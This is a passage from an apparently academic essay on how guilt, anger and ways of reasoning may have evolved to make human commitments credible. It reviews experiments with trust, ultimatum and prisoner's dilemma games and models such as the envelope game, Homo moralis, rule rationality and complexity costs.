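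Faces may also reveal more while people are deciding whether to cooperate. In *You can judge a book by its cover* (2007), Verplaetse, Vanneste and Braeckman photographed 112 people before they played a prisoner's dilemma, during a practice round, and as they clicked on their choice in the real game. In the first experiment, 106 other students saw 64 of these pictures for five seconds each and guessed who had cooperated.

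| Picture | Cooperators identified | Defectors identified |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face before the game | 48% | 48% |
| Practice round, no money at stake | 52% | 53% |
| Real decision | 59% | 66% |

This pattern fits the idea that a passing emotion shows in the face. If fixed features revealed cheats, the neutral pictures would have revealed them too. However, only 25 of the pictures analyzed came from real decisions, so the result could depend on a few unusually expressive people. The players were also sitting at computers with no partner in view and had no reason to control their faces, unlike a cheat who is talking to his victim.

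### Faces that change an offer

A reliable sign is useless if nobody acts on it. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe a test they published with Steven Pinker in 2014. They ran an online ultimatum game with one dollar to divide. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand and a short video of the responder's face. The responder was in fact an actress who demanded either 50% or 70% of the money and looked either angry or neutral.

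When the responder demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%. Reed and DeScioli argue that a threat to reject less than half is believable anyway, because people often do reject such offers, whereas a threat to reject less than 70% needs something to make it believable. If anger only made proposers feel guilty or intimidated, it should have raised offers in both cases. But people commonly offer about half in this game without any demand, so an angry face may have had little room to raise offers when she demanded 50%.

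The experiment supports the claim that anger makes threats more credible, but the actress did not intend to lose money out of anger. Her training let her benefit from a commitment she didn't have. If such acting is easy outside the laboratory, proposers should eventually stop believing angry threats.

The results for smiles are the reverse. Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues (2012) filmed 158 people talking before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not the smile involved the muscle around the eyes that researchers take as a mark of real feeling. But people who received more smiles did not reliably cooperate more. They may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to exploit a cooperator. A smile that attracts exploitation is no use as a commitment unless the other player wants to return cooperation or can choose partners.

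A record of past behaviour is harder to fake than a facial expression. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) let proposers in some ultimatum games see which offers a responder had accepted or rejected before. Responders then demanded more, which suggests that they expected a tough reputation to bring them better offers. Part of their toughness was therefore strategic, but they also rejected low offers when nobody could see their record and rejection could bring them no benefit in the experiment. Most experiments give other players no way to learn who is committed, so they measure what people lose through commitment but not what they might gain from it.

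### Why the order of moves matters

Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen argued in 2021 that biologists had been studying the wrong game. Most models of the evolution of cooperation use a prisoner's dilemma in which both players choose at once. Van Veelen admits in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank’s book*, an article for Cambridge University Press, that he had written several such papers himself. In these models, cooperation is usually explained by players being related, tending to meet their own type, or meeting repeatedly. Researchers then assume that people carry the resulting kindness and reciprocity into other games.

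In the trust and ultimatum games, one player moves after the other, so the first player's choice can depend on what the second is known to want. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's trust game, a truster can keep 3 euros or hand them to a trustee, which doubles them to 6. If she knows that the trustee wants to return 4, she can hand over the money and end up with 4 euros instead of 3, while he gets 2 instead of nothing. In their ultimatum game, with 4 euros to divide, a selfish responder accepts an offer of 1. If the proposer knows that a responder would rather have nothing than accept less than 2, he offers 2.

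In both the trust game and the ultimatum game, being known to be committed raises fitness, even among unrelated people who meet only once. A committed trustee may also gain because trusters choose him over others. In the ultimatum game, partner choice hurts a committed responder, since proposers would prefer one who accepts anything. Stubbornness therefore helps a responder most when the proposer can't leave for someone else.

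Their third example concerns friendship. Two people each have an even and independent chance of good luck, which brings 3, or bad luck, which brings nothing. If only one is lucky, he can share so that both end with 2. People who never share average 1.5, and people who always share average 1.75. Once the luck is known, however, the lucky one always does better by keeping his 3. A friend who truly cares will share anyway, so people benefit from having such friends and from being able to distinguish them from people who only act warmly. Akdeniz and van Veelen think this explains why people value sincerity, and why they say "you would have done the same for me" to someone who may never have the chance.

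Their case against the idea that kindness is carried over from life among relatives rests on how people react to each other's choices. If altruism evolved among relatives, a person should give another's gains a fixed weight based on how closely related they are. But as in the trust and theft games, Hirshleifer's passions can explain both rewarding a truster and punishing a proposer, while no fixed weight can explain both.

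Economists have tried to explain both the rejection of unfair offers and the repayment of trust by a dislike of unequal outcomes, but experiments count against this too. Armin Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that 44% of responders rejected a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves when the proposer could have offered 5 each. Only 9% rejected the same split when his only alternative was to take all 10. James Cox (2004) found that trustees returned more money when a truster had chosen to send it than when they received the same sum without anyone choosing to send it. People who cared only about the final division would have acted the same way in both versions of each experiment.

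This fits the idea that anger and gratitude evolved to influence other people's choices, since punishing a proposer who had nothing better to offer would be pointless. It also fits ordinary reciprocity, which evolves when people meet repeatedly and return what they receive. The experiments rule out a fixed degree of kindness more clearly than they show that emotions work as commitments.

Another possibility is that groups with helpful norms of fairness outcompeted groups without them. John Kagel and colleagues (1996) used chips worth three times as much to one player as to the other. If fairness norms served the group, people should give more chips to the player who gains most from them, but they tended to do the opposite. Akdeniz and van Veelen also point to gangsters, who punish people for paying too little protection money. Such punishment makes the group poorer and the division more unequal,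 but a reputation for it benefits the gangster.

Part of the case that human emotions work as commitments is a comparison with other species. Human hunter-gatherers are about as closely related within their groups as chimpanzees or gorillas are, and many animals meet the same partners again and again. Relatedness and repetition therefore don't explain why people cooperate so much more. Chimpanzees also accept very unequal offers in versions of the ultimatum game. On this account, people are distinctive in making a living through joint plans in which one person does his part before another, which creates many commitment problems. People also have the language to make promises and the ability to work out what others want, without which nobody could respond to a commitment.

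The comparison is suggestive, but humans are the only species in it with joint plans of this kind, and they also have language, gossip and inherited customs, any of which could explain the difference. Akdeniz and van Veelen also set aside the problem of mimics to look at how people behave. They conclude that evolution must have found a way to make commitments credible, and they expect a permanent contest between committed people, pretenders and those who try to tell them apart. This reverses the usual order of the argument by taking the behaviour as evidence that detection works well enough, which is convincing only if nothing else explains the behaviour.

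### Generosity as a safe mistake

Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) offer an explanation that doesn't require detection. People can rarely be certain that they won't meet someone again. Wrongly treating a lasting relationship as a single meeting may lose them years of cooperation, while the opposite mistake loses them one favour. Selection should therefore make them lean towards generosity.

Suppose cooperating with a stranger leaves a person 2 points worse off if they never meet again, but starts a relationship worth 20 points if they do. If the probability of meeting again is *p*, cooperating is better on average when 20*p* is more than 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 1/11. Someone who is 90% sure that he will never see the stranger again still does better on average by cooperating. When Delton and colleagues simulated populations facing this kind of uncertainty, individuals evolved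 to be generous even towards partners they believed they would meet only once.

Jagau and van Veelen (2017) object that there is a better way to handle the uncertainty. A person can defect at the first meeting and start cooperating only if there is a second. He then exploits everyone he never meets again and still gets most of the benefit from the rest. This works if his partners give him another chance, but if they end the relationship after one betrayal, he loses the 20 after all. Delton's result therefore depends on which strategies are possible.

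Akdeniz and van Veelen also object that people in experiments adjust quite accurately to the chance that a game will continue. But this fits Delton's theory, which predicts that people will cooperate more when future meetings are more likely. A better objection is that meetings may be frequent but important ones rare. Neighbours can trade small favours every week and have only one chance in their lives to rescue or betray each other. Commitment could protect them on that occasion, when repetition gives little protection.

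The safe-mistake theory may also apply to the experiments on detection. Sparks and colleagues suggest that students who have just talked for half an hour may behave as if their reputations were at stake, whatever the experimenter says about anonymity. Promises are harder for the theory to explain. In Vanberg's experiment, deciders treated people they had made a promise to differently from people who had received a promise from another player, though they had no more reason to expect to meet one than the other again. A general habit of protecting one's reputation for keeping promises could produce this difference, but uncertainty about meeting again doesn't explain it by itself.

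### Anger as a demand for better treatment

Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2009) tested the theory that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment. If it did, people with more bargaining power should get angry more easily. They found that stronger men, who can do more harm, and more attractive women, who can withhold more valuable benefits, were more prone to anger and said they won more conflicts.

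Hirshleifer's commitment theory also predicts the result for strength. In the theft game, more thieves could ignore an owner's temper before it left him worse off if punishing each one lost him 3 instead of 12. Strong people usually lose less in a fight, so selection could give them worse tempers under either theory. The result for attractive women favours the bargaining theory, because the commitment theory makes no particular prediction about them.

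Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, give a broader reason to doubt that anger must be a commitment if it harms the angry person. They describe an emotion as a program that coordinates many other programs. When someone alone at night fears that a predator is following him, his hearing sharpens, his hunger disappears, and he starts to think about hiding places. His facial expression is only one of these effects. Each emotion suits situations that were common among human ancestors, and it may misfire now. Jealous violence, for example, could once drive off a rival but now often leads to prison. So the harm people do to themselves by acting on anger doesn't show that anger evolved because it binds them.

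Apologies may help distinguish the theories. If anger is a demand for better treatment, it should fade once the offender shows he will behave better. If it is a commitment to punish, an apology shouldn't remove it so easily, because thieves would have little to fear if they could escape punishment by apologising. In *Predictable and predictive emotions*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) had people play a trust game in which trustees made promises, and then rate 20 emotions. They then announced an unexpected second game, before which trustees could send a message. The emotions people reported after the first game predicted who apologised and who trusted again, and apologies often helped promise-breakers regain trust.

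This fits the bargaining theory better, at least when people will deal with each other again. It also shows that guilt can be useful even if nobody detected it beforehand, since it can lead people to repair a relationship they have damaged.

People's behavior in private, however, suggests that emotions do work as commitments. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) used a version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who rejected an offer lost her own share while the proposer kept his. Between 30% and 40% of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60% to 70% in the ordinary game. About as many rejected them when the proposer would never find out. In that case, rejecting an offer couldn't punish him, make the outcome more equal or persuade him to treat them better. Yamagishi's team concluded that anger commits people to a way of acting even when it achieves nothing. Supporters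 of the bargaining theory can reply that anger evolved where offenders usually did find out. The drop from the ordinary game also suggests that many people reject unfair offers only when doing so hurts the proposer.

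## Did selection change only motives, or ways of reasoning too?

In the models of guilt, anger and altruism, what people want changes but how they make decisions does not. But selection could also have made promises believable by changing how people think before they act, such as what they bother to find out, which situations they treat as alike, or how they predict what others will do. Economists and biologists have modelled each of these changes, and in the best-known model people become trustworthy by reasoning less.

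### Cooperating without looking

Someone who agrees at once to proofread a colleague's paper makes a better impression than someone who first asks how many pages it has, even if both do it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak explain this in *Cooperate without looking* (2015) with a model they call the envelope game. It has two players, here called the helper and the partner, and each round has four steps.

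1. Chance decides whether the helper's temptation to defect is low or high, and the answer goes into a sealed envelope.
2. The helper opens the envelope or leaves it closed.
3. He cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen both of his choices, continues or ends the relationship. If she continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

Suppose cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1. Defection gives the helper 2 when the temptation is low and 12 when it is high, and gives the partner −5 in either case. The temptation is low in 80% of rounds. The probability of another round, *w*, is 0.8, so a relationship lasts five rounds on average if neither player ends it early. The helper's total payoff depends on what the partner objects to.

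| Helper | Partner ends it if he looks | Partner ends it if he defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
| Looks and cooperates only if the temptation is low | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Always defects | 4 | 4 |

If the partner objects only to defection, the helper does best by looking. He cooperates until the 12 comes up and then takes it, so he earns 8.9 and she loses 0.56 on average. If she leaves as soon as he looks, he does best to keep the envelope closed and cooperate, which earns them 5 each.

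In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × low temptation + (1 − *p*) × high temptation,

where *a* is the helper's payoff from cooperating and *p* is the chance that the temptation is low. The left side is what the whole relationship is worth to him, here 5. The right side is what he could expect from defecting blindly, here 4. If the partner allowed him to look, the relationship would have to be worth at least as much as the high temptation, which is 12. Not looking therefore replaces the largest temptation with the average one.

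The partner has reason to object to looking only if a helper who looks is bad for her on average. With these numbers, such a helper brings her 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 per round. If defection left her with −3 instead of −5, he would bring her 0.2, and she could tolerate his calculating. Hoffman and his colleagues conclude that people should mind calculation most where large temptations are rare and betrayal does serious harm. They suggest this is why many people are shocked when someone even considers selling a child, whatever that person decides.

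Hoffman and colleagues argue that when the helper never looks, it is still worthwhile for the partner to keep checking as long as there is even a small chance that he will. Not every partner has to check. With the numbers above, a helper who looks and defects when tempted does worse than one who never looks as long as at least 68% of partners leave people who look. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from thousands of random mixtures of strategies. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, but others settled on helpers who always defect and partners who nearly always leave, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs are.

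The model's account of love differs from Frank's. In Frank's account, people in love visibly commit themselves to staying, but critics object that someone could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman's team assumes only that a person can't secretly study the alternatives, which they consider more realistic because looking takes time and often involves asking questions. Their account also predicts that a lasting change in someone's prospects, such as unexpected success, can end love, but a single attractive offer shouldn't. They describe anger similarly, as punishing without looking at what the punisher stands to lose.

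The assumption is plausible for someone who has to ask how long a paper is, but weaker for someone who already knows. A business partner with twenty years in the trade can estimate what he would gain by cheating without asking anyone. He is a mimic like Frank's, except that he hides his knowledge rather than his feelings.

### A single meeting

The helper in the envelope game also has a selfish reason to cooperate, because he wants the relationship to continue. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) removes this reason by having the players interact only once. The helper first decides whether to look, and the partner then decides whether to deal with him. If she does, he cooperates or defects.

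Suppose the helper and his partner each get 2 if he cooperates and 0 if she walks away. If he defects, he gets 0 or 6, depending on what is in the envelope, and she gets −14. Backward induction gives three results, depending on how often the temptation is low.

| Chance that defecting brings him 0 | What happens | Helper earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Partner walks away | 0 |
| 75% | Helper doesn't look, and cooperates | 2 |
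| 90% | Helper looks, and defects when it brings him 6 | 2.4 |

At 75%, a helper who hasn't looked cooperates, because he expects 2 from cooperating and only 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 from defecting. A helper who has looked would defect a quarter of the time, giving his partner an average of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 14 = −2, so she wouldn't deal with him. At 50%, even a helper who hasn't looked expects more from defecting (3) than from cooperating (2), so she can't trust him either. At 90%, a helper who looks defects rarely enough that she accepts him.

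With these payoffs, cooperating without looking is the equilibrium when the chance of a low temptation is at least 2/3 but below 7/8. Hilbe and colleagues find that this range is widest when defecting benefits the helper little and harms the partner a lot. It is also wider if the helper is most tempted to defect when defecting would hurt the partner most.

This helper doesn't need guilt to cooperate, and he never acts against his own preferences. Like a selfish trustee, he takes the option with the higher expected payoff given what he knows. He cooperates because he doesn't know when betrayal would benefit him. A resolute person, by contrast, could open the envelope, see the 6 and still cooperate.

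But not looking works only if the helper stays ignorant until he acts. In the model, he can look only before the partner decides, whereas in life people often learn how tempting a betrayal is after the other person has relied on them. The colleague who agreed at once to proofread the paper may discover that it is 400 pages long. Not having asked helped him win her trust, but it gives him no reason to do the work now. If he does it anyway, something else, such as guilt, is making him keep his word. So not looking can add to a motive like guilt, but it can't always replace one.

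### Do people calculate less when others are watching?

If people avoid calculating to win trust, they should calculate less when others can see how they decide. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people could weigh the cost of cooperating before they decided. In the first, people chose whether to find out the exact cost. In the second, the experimenters measured how long people spent considering it. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers placed more trust in uncalculating cooperators, who were in fact more trustworthy.

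In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs of people. The experimenters told one member of each pair, the decider, that a player in an earlier game had trusted someone with all her money and got nothing back. They had invented this game. The decider had 10 pence and could spend some of it to help the victim. He knew that helping would take between 0 and 10 pence, and he could check the exact amount before choosing. The other member, the observer, then decided how much of her own 10 pence to entrust to him. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and he chose what share to return.

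When the observer couldn't see whether the decider had checked, 78% of deciders checked, compared with 69% when she could. Helpers who hadn't checked returned 48.7% of what they received, while those who had returned 43.5%. So people adjust how they decide when others are watching, and not checking is a real but weak sign of trustworthiness.

The evidence that observers use this sign is less clear. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to helpers who had, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among participants who had understood the instructions very well, the gap was wider (68.3% versus 62.7%) and only just significant. Whether the decider had helped mattered far more than whether they had checked, since people who hadn't helped received only about 29%.

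Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to reproduce one main result from each of 26 online studies and succeeded with 14. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt on Jordan and colleagues' study as a failure, in its entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. The replication covered only one result, so it doesn't count equally against all of the study's claims. But together with Engeler and Raihani's results, it suggests that any gain in trust from not calculating is small, at least between strangers playing for very small sums.

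Engeler and Raihani ran a similar experiment on punishment, in which the decider could pay to take money from the cheat instead of helping the victim. Again, fewer people checked what it would cost them when observers could see whether they checked (54% compared with 67%). Observers didn't trust punishers more for not checking, and those punishers weren't significantly more trustworthy. This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that anger is a way of punishing without looking at the cost, because the experiment didn't measure whether anyone was deterred. An owner who punishes thieves without counting the cost needs them to stay away, whether or not anyone trusts him.

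Observers seem to care whether a kind act could have been calculated. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people divide money either generously or meanly before a trust game. Only some of them knew that the game would follow and that their choice might matter in it. When trusters could be sure what someone had chosen, they trusted a generous person more if that person hadn't known about the game. This fits the envelope game, but it fits Frank's theory equally well, because generosity with no foreseeable reward is good evidence of a generous motive.

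Hoffman and his colleagues also cite experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly. They suggest that intuitive cooperation may have evolved partly because it makes people less responsive to what they give up by cooperating. But in *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications of one of these experiments, published by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak in 2012, and found results consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation. Excluding people who missed the time limits could create an apparent effect. The envelope game doesn't require cooperation to be the faster choice, but the replications remove one piece of evidence that people's first impulse is to cooperate.

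### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

A person who doesn't look leaves a question out of her reasoning. Selection could also have added one, such as "What if everyone acted as I am about to?" The philosopher Immanuel Kant made a version of this question the test of a moral rule. In 2013, Alger and Weibull wrote it as a preference, the partly moral one that they call *Homo moralis*. Someone with this preference maximises

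(1 − κ) × her own payoff + κ × the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does.

The first payoff depends on what her partner really does, and the second on an imaginary case in which he copies her. The weight κ (kappa) ranges from 0, where she is selfish, to 1, where she considers only the imaginary case.

Selection can favour this preference even if nobody can see it, as long as people of the same type meet more often than they would by chance. This is called assortative matching, and its degree, σ (sigma), is here the chance that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of her own type. For example, if each child copies the type of one parent at random, σ is one half for games between siblings.

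Frank's joint venture shows why κ should equal σ. Suppose a few cheats appear in an honest population. Cheats earn 2 with each other and 6 with honest people, so if σ, a newcomer's chance of meeting its own kind, is 0.6, they average 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. Honest people earn 4 with each other, so the cheats die out. Now suppose someone considers cheating an honest partner, and gives a weight κ of 0.6 to the imaginary case where everyone does as she does. She would get 6 by cheating, but only 2 if everyone cheated, so she values cheating at 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. She values honesty at 4, so she stays honest. Both calculations give 3.6 because κ equals σ.

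The same reasoning works in any game of this sort. If everyone plays *x*, a few newcomers who play *y* earn

(1 − σ) × (payoff from *y* against *x*) + σ × (payoff from *y* against *y*).

Residents whose κ equals σ already choose the action that maximizes this sum. A newcomer therefore can't do better by acting differently, and since preferences are hidden, she can't change how the residents treat her either.

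In the joint venture, anyone with a κ above one half is honest, so selection affects a κ of 0.6 and a κ of 0.9 in the same way. Selection separates values of κ more finely in the project game, where people choose how much effort to put in, because both too little and too much morality reduce fitness. If σ is 0.5, people with a κ of 0.5 put in 0.8 each and earn 0.48. Selfish newcomers among them put in 0.686 and earn 0.470 on average, while newcomers with a κ of 1 put in 1 and earn 0.450 on average.

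Alger and Weibull note that rare types may meet each other more often because offspring stay near where they were born. This assortative matching is a different route to good conduct from the one Hirshleifer and Frank proposed. *Homo moralis* does well because the people she meets tend to be like her. Nobody treats her better because of her type, and she has no need to show it.

*Homo moralis* is also hard to classify. Formally, she has a preference and maximises it like anyone else. But while guilt attaches a value to a betrayal that really happens, the second part of her utility attaches a value to what would happen if her partner acted as she does, even though her partner may act quite differently. It is odd to say that she wants an imaginary result. It seems more natural to say that she has a way of reasoning, which Alger and Weibull have written as a preference so that they can study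 how it evolves.

### One rule for several games

People may also bind themselves by not distinguishing between situations. Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter studied this in *Rule Rationality* (2016). An act-rational player chooses the best action in each game separately, while a rule-rational player groups several games and follows one rule for all of them. This can be an advantage if the other player may notice the grouping.

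Suppose a trustee meets two kinds of deal, private and public, equally often. In both, he gets 2 if he honours the truster's trust and 1 if she holds back. If he betrays her, he gets 3 in a private deal but only 0.5 in a public one, because other customers hear of it. The truster knows which kind of deal she is in, and she prefers to trust him only if he will honour her trust.

| Trustee | Public deal | Private deal | Average |
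|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each deal separately | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Has one rule for both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If he judges each deal separately, he would betray her in private deals, so she trusts him only in public ones. If he follows one rule for both kinds of deal, betraying her would bring him an average of (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75, while honouring her trust brings him 2, so he honours it. She can then trust him in private deals too.

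This trustee has ordinary selfish wants and still maximises, but over a whole class of deals. He would lose the advantage if trusters couldn't tell how he classifies deals. A mimic who seemed to treat all deals alike but betrayed people in private would average 2.5. Heller and Winter also connect act rationality to games in which no player could gain by committing himself first. The trust game is consistent with this, because the trustee would gain by committing himself and so could gain from a rule.

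Rule rationality could explain some of the behaviour that other theories attribute to emotion. A person who follows the rule "never accept an insulting offer" will reject one even from a stranger he will never meet again. He doesn't need to be angry, as long as he applies the rule to strangers and neighbours alike.

### Predicting what others want

Selection has probably greatly improved one kind of reasoning, the ability to work out what other people want. Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson's *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016) models how this could happen. In the model, people play many different games, and new outcomes occasionally appear, so they keep facing games they have never played. Less sophisticated players learn what to do in each game by playing it, while sophisticated players learn what others prefer and use this to predict how they will act in a new game.

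The advantage comes from having less to learn. If there are 20 possible outcomes, they form 190 pairs, so a sophisticated player, who learns which outcome in each pair another player prefers, has 190 facts to learn. An unsophisticated player has to learn each game separately. A game in which two players each choose once between two moves has four possible endings, and there are 116,280 ways to fill them with different outcomes. Adding one more outcome gives the sophisticated player 20 new pairs to learn about and the unsophisticated player 27,360 new games. Robalino and Robson found that sophistication has an advantage even if the extra thinking it requires slightly reduces fitness. But new outcomes must appear at a moderate rate. If they come too quickly, nobody has time to learn other people's preferences, and if they never come, everyone eventually learns every game.

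The ability to predict other people makes committed motives more useful. If a truster has seen that a man hates betraying people, she can predict that he will be honest in a kind of deal neither of them has met before. Without this ability, she would have to see him in each kind of deal first. It also helps a deceiver work out what his victim wants to believe. But predicting other people better doesn't commit anyone to being honest. A sophisticated trustee who feels no guilt still betrays the truster, and may be better at judging when to do so.

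So the claim that selection changed only motives is too strong if it covers all reasoning. The narrower claim that matters for commitment is that people keep costly promises because of what they want, not because they have a different rule for turning wants into actions.

### Telling a motive from a procedure

This narrower claim is hard to test because the same behaviour can fit either description. Alger and Weibull point out that their definition of a stable preference also covers individuals who can only play one fixed strategy, because one can describe them as preferring that strategy to any other, whatever happens. One can likewise describe a trustee whose decision procedure has changed as liking to keep his word.

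The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In the game studied by Hilbe and his colleagues, a selfish helper may cooperate without knowing that defecting would have benefited him more. They note that someone who sees only the last stage of the game may conclude that he is altruistic.

Changing the size of the temptation would help distinguish a change in motives from a change in reasoning. Suppose guilt feels as bad to a trustee as a loss of 1.5, and the gain from betrayal rises from 3 to 5. Betraying is now worth 3.5 to him and honouring is still worth 2, so he betrays. A trustee with an updateless policy would still honour, because people wouldn't trust someone they knew would betray them, however much he could gain. The responders in Dufwenberg and his colleagues' study behaved more like the guilty trustee, since they punished far less often when it cost them more. In the game without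 messages, the first mover couldn't tell what kind of responder she faced, so an individual responder's best policy would have been never to punish.

Preferences that lead to the same behavior in a familiar game can lead to different behavior in a new one. In the project game, altruists who give a partner's payoff half the weight of their own put in 0.8 each, as people with a κ of 0.5 do. Suppose instead that two people each choose between systems A and B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. An altruist who knows her partner has already chosen B will also choose B, because that is better for both of them. Someone with a κ of 0.6 in the same position values B at 1 and A at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she chooses A and both get nothing. Anyone who did this knowingly would be guided by something like Kant's question, since no concern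 for herself or her partner could explain the choice.

A person who follows the best policy should stop punishing if the offender can never find out what sort of person he is dealing with. In the experiment by Yamagishi and his colleagues, many responders still gave up money to reject unfair offers in private. This counts against the idea that they were following the best policy, but a rule-rational person who doesn't distinguish private offers from public ones would also reject them. Experimenters could tell him from an angry person by pointing out the difference and giving him practice. If he has only been applying a rule too widely, he should learn to accept private offers, whereas an angry person would still want to reject them.

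The brain damage that seems to have weakened guilt in Krajbich's six patients also made them less trustworthy. That should not have happened if trustworthiness came entirely from reasoning about which policy is best, although the damage may have affected more than guilt.

Engeler and Raihani's results suggest that avoiding calculation is itself partly a matter of motive. Some people avoided checking what helping would cost them only when others could see, which looks like strategy. But 22% didn't check even when nobody would know, though checking was free. Hoffman and his colleagues expect this, since they think most people avoid looking because it feels wrong, not because they have worked out that avoiding it benefits them. Some of the 22% may simply not have cared about a few pence. A better test would use larger sums and let people open the envelope in private after their partner had already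 decided to trust them. Someone who had avoided looking only to win trust would now open it, and his response to a large temptation would show whether he also had a conscience.

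## Why would selection work through motives instead of a better decision procedure?

A trustee who follows the best policy earns as much in the trust game as one who feels guilt, so the payoffs can't explain why people ended up with guilt. The explanation must lie in something the game leaves out, such as what other people can see, how much effort thinking takes, or what mutations can easily change. Of the six main candidates, only some would matter to a perfect reasoner.

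### Feelings show in the body

Frank argued that a trustee who feels sympathy may show it in his face. No expression reveals that a trustee has worked out that honesty is the best policy. He may pause to think, but so would a trustee planning to cheat.

This difference could be enough to favour guilt. Suppose trusters trust only people whose commitment they recognise, and they recognise guilt 80% of the time but a good policy only 40% of the time. If a trustee gets 2 when trusted and 1 otherwise, a trustee prone to guilt averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, while one with the policy averages 1.4. Guilt would spread even though the policy works just as well whenever trusters recognise it.

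Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, objects to all explanations that rely on visible preferences, because selection would favour mimics who display the preferences without having them. This is a serious problem for commitment in general, but it is no reason to expect policies rather than feelings. A selfish person can also pretend to follow a good policy, so the comparison depends on which is harder to fake.

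People can also learn how someone decides without reading his face. A colleague who asks how many pages a paper has before agreeing to proofread it shows that he is calculating, and a person's record shows whether he kept his word even when doing so hurt him. The detection experiments tested whether people could predict cooperation, not whether they read motives better than decision procedures, so the gap between 80% and 40% is an assumption.

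### One motive covers many situations

In the project game, altruism helps because a selfish partner who expects extra effort works harder too. But a person can commit to extra effort without being altruistic. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, add people who take one fixed action, whatever their partner is like, and whose partners know this.

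Suppose a newcomer always puts in 0.714. A selfish partner's best reply is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.714 = 0.679, and the newcomer earns 0.4464. That is more than the 0.4444 that selfish people earn with each other, and slightly more than the 0.4463 that an altruist with a weight of 1/3 earns with a selfish partner. A fixed action also protects a person from other people's commitments. In the market game, a spiteful trader gains because a selfish rival sells less, but a rival who always sells the same amount does not cut back.

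In their first proposition, DiGiovanni and colleagues identify two kinds of population that no newcomer can beat in a broad class of two-player games, including the project game. In one, everybody always takes the action that selfish people would settle on, which is 2/3 in the project game. In the other, everybody is an optimiser, someone who works out the best reply to each partner, and they all give the partner's payoff the same weight, one that does at least as well as any other. In the project game, that weight is 1/3.

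But neither population is evolutionarily stable, because some newcomers do equally well and could become common by chance. Among the altruists, for example, everyone puts in 0.75 and earns 0.469, and a newcomer who always puts in 0.75 earns the same. If such newcomers became common, a selfish person could exploit them by putting in 0.688 and earning 0.473, because they wouldn't cut back in response.

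The second proposition adds the assumption that working out the best reply reduces an optimiser's fitness, however slightly. In a single game, the only stable population is then the one in which everyone always puts in 2/3. People who put in 0.75 out of habit displace the altruists because they earn the same without losing fitness to calculation. But they lose in turn to people who always put in 0.688, and so on down to 2/3, where nobody gains by changing.

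The comparison changes when people play many games, because a player who relies on fixed actions may need a different one for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalise each player for every separate number that guides his behaviour. A player with fixed actions is penalised for each different action, while an optimiser is penalised for one weight and for the optimising itself. In some of their simulations, the penalty is 0.002 per number and 0.00001 for optimising.

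| Different actions needed | Fixed player pays | Optimiser pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.00201 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.00201 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.00201 |

The optimiser is at a disadvantage because he has to use the same weight in every game. Suppose people play the project game and the market game equally often. The stable weight is 1/3 in the first and −0.2 in the second, and a single weight for both settles at about 0.15. People with this weight average 0.3090 across the two games. A fixed player among them who always puts in 0.730 on projects and 0.438 in the market averages 0.3104. He gains 0.0014 by fitting his actions to each game, which is worthwhile only if having a second rule lowers his payoff by less than that. If he avoided that loss by using the same action in both games, he would average at most 0.292.

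The simulation results match this calculation. Each simulation ran for 30 rounds and began with ten players using random strategies. In each round, a player usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population. The chance of switching to a random strategy started at 1% and fell to zero after round 20. With these two games, a charge of 0.0015 per number was enough for optimisers who cared about their partner's payoff to take over in every mixture tested. With no charge, most populations ended up acting as selfish people would.

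The mixture of games determined which motive spread. When the two games were equally common, players became altruistic. When most games were harmless but a few involved strong competition, players became spiteful, and making the competitive games more common had little further effect. When players hardly affected one another in either game, the weight they put on each other's payoffs settled near zero. When one game made up only one in 20,000 meetings, always taking the same action beat any motive, because there was too little variety to justify optimising.

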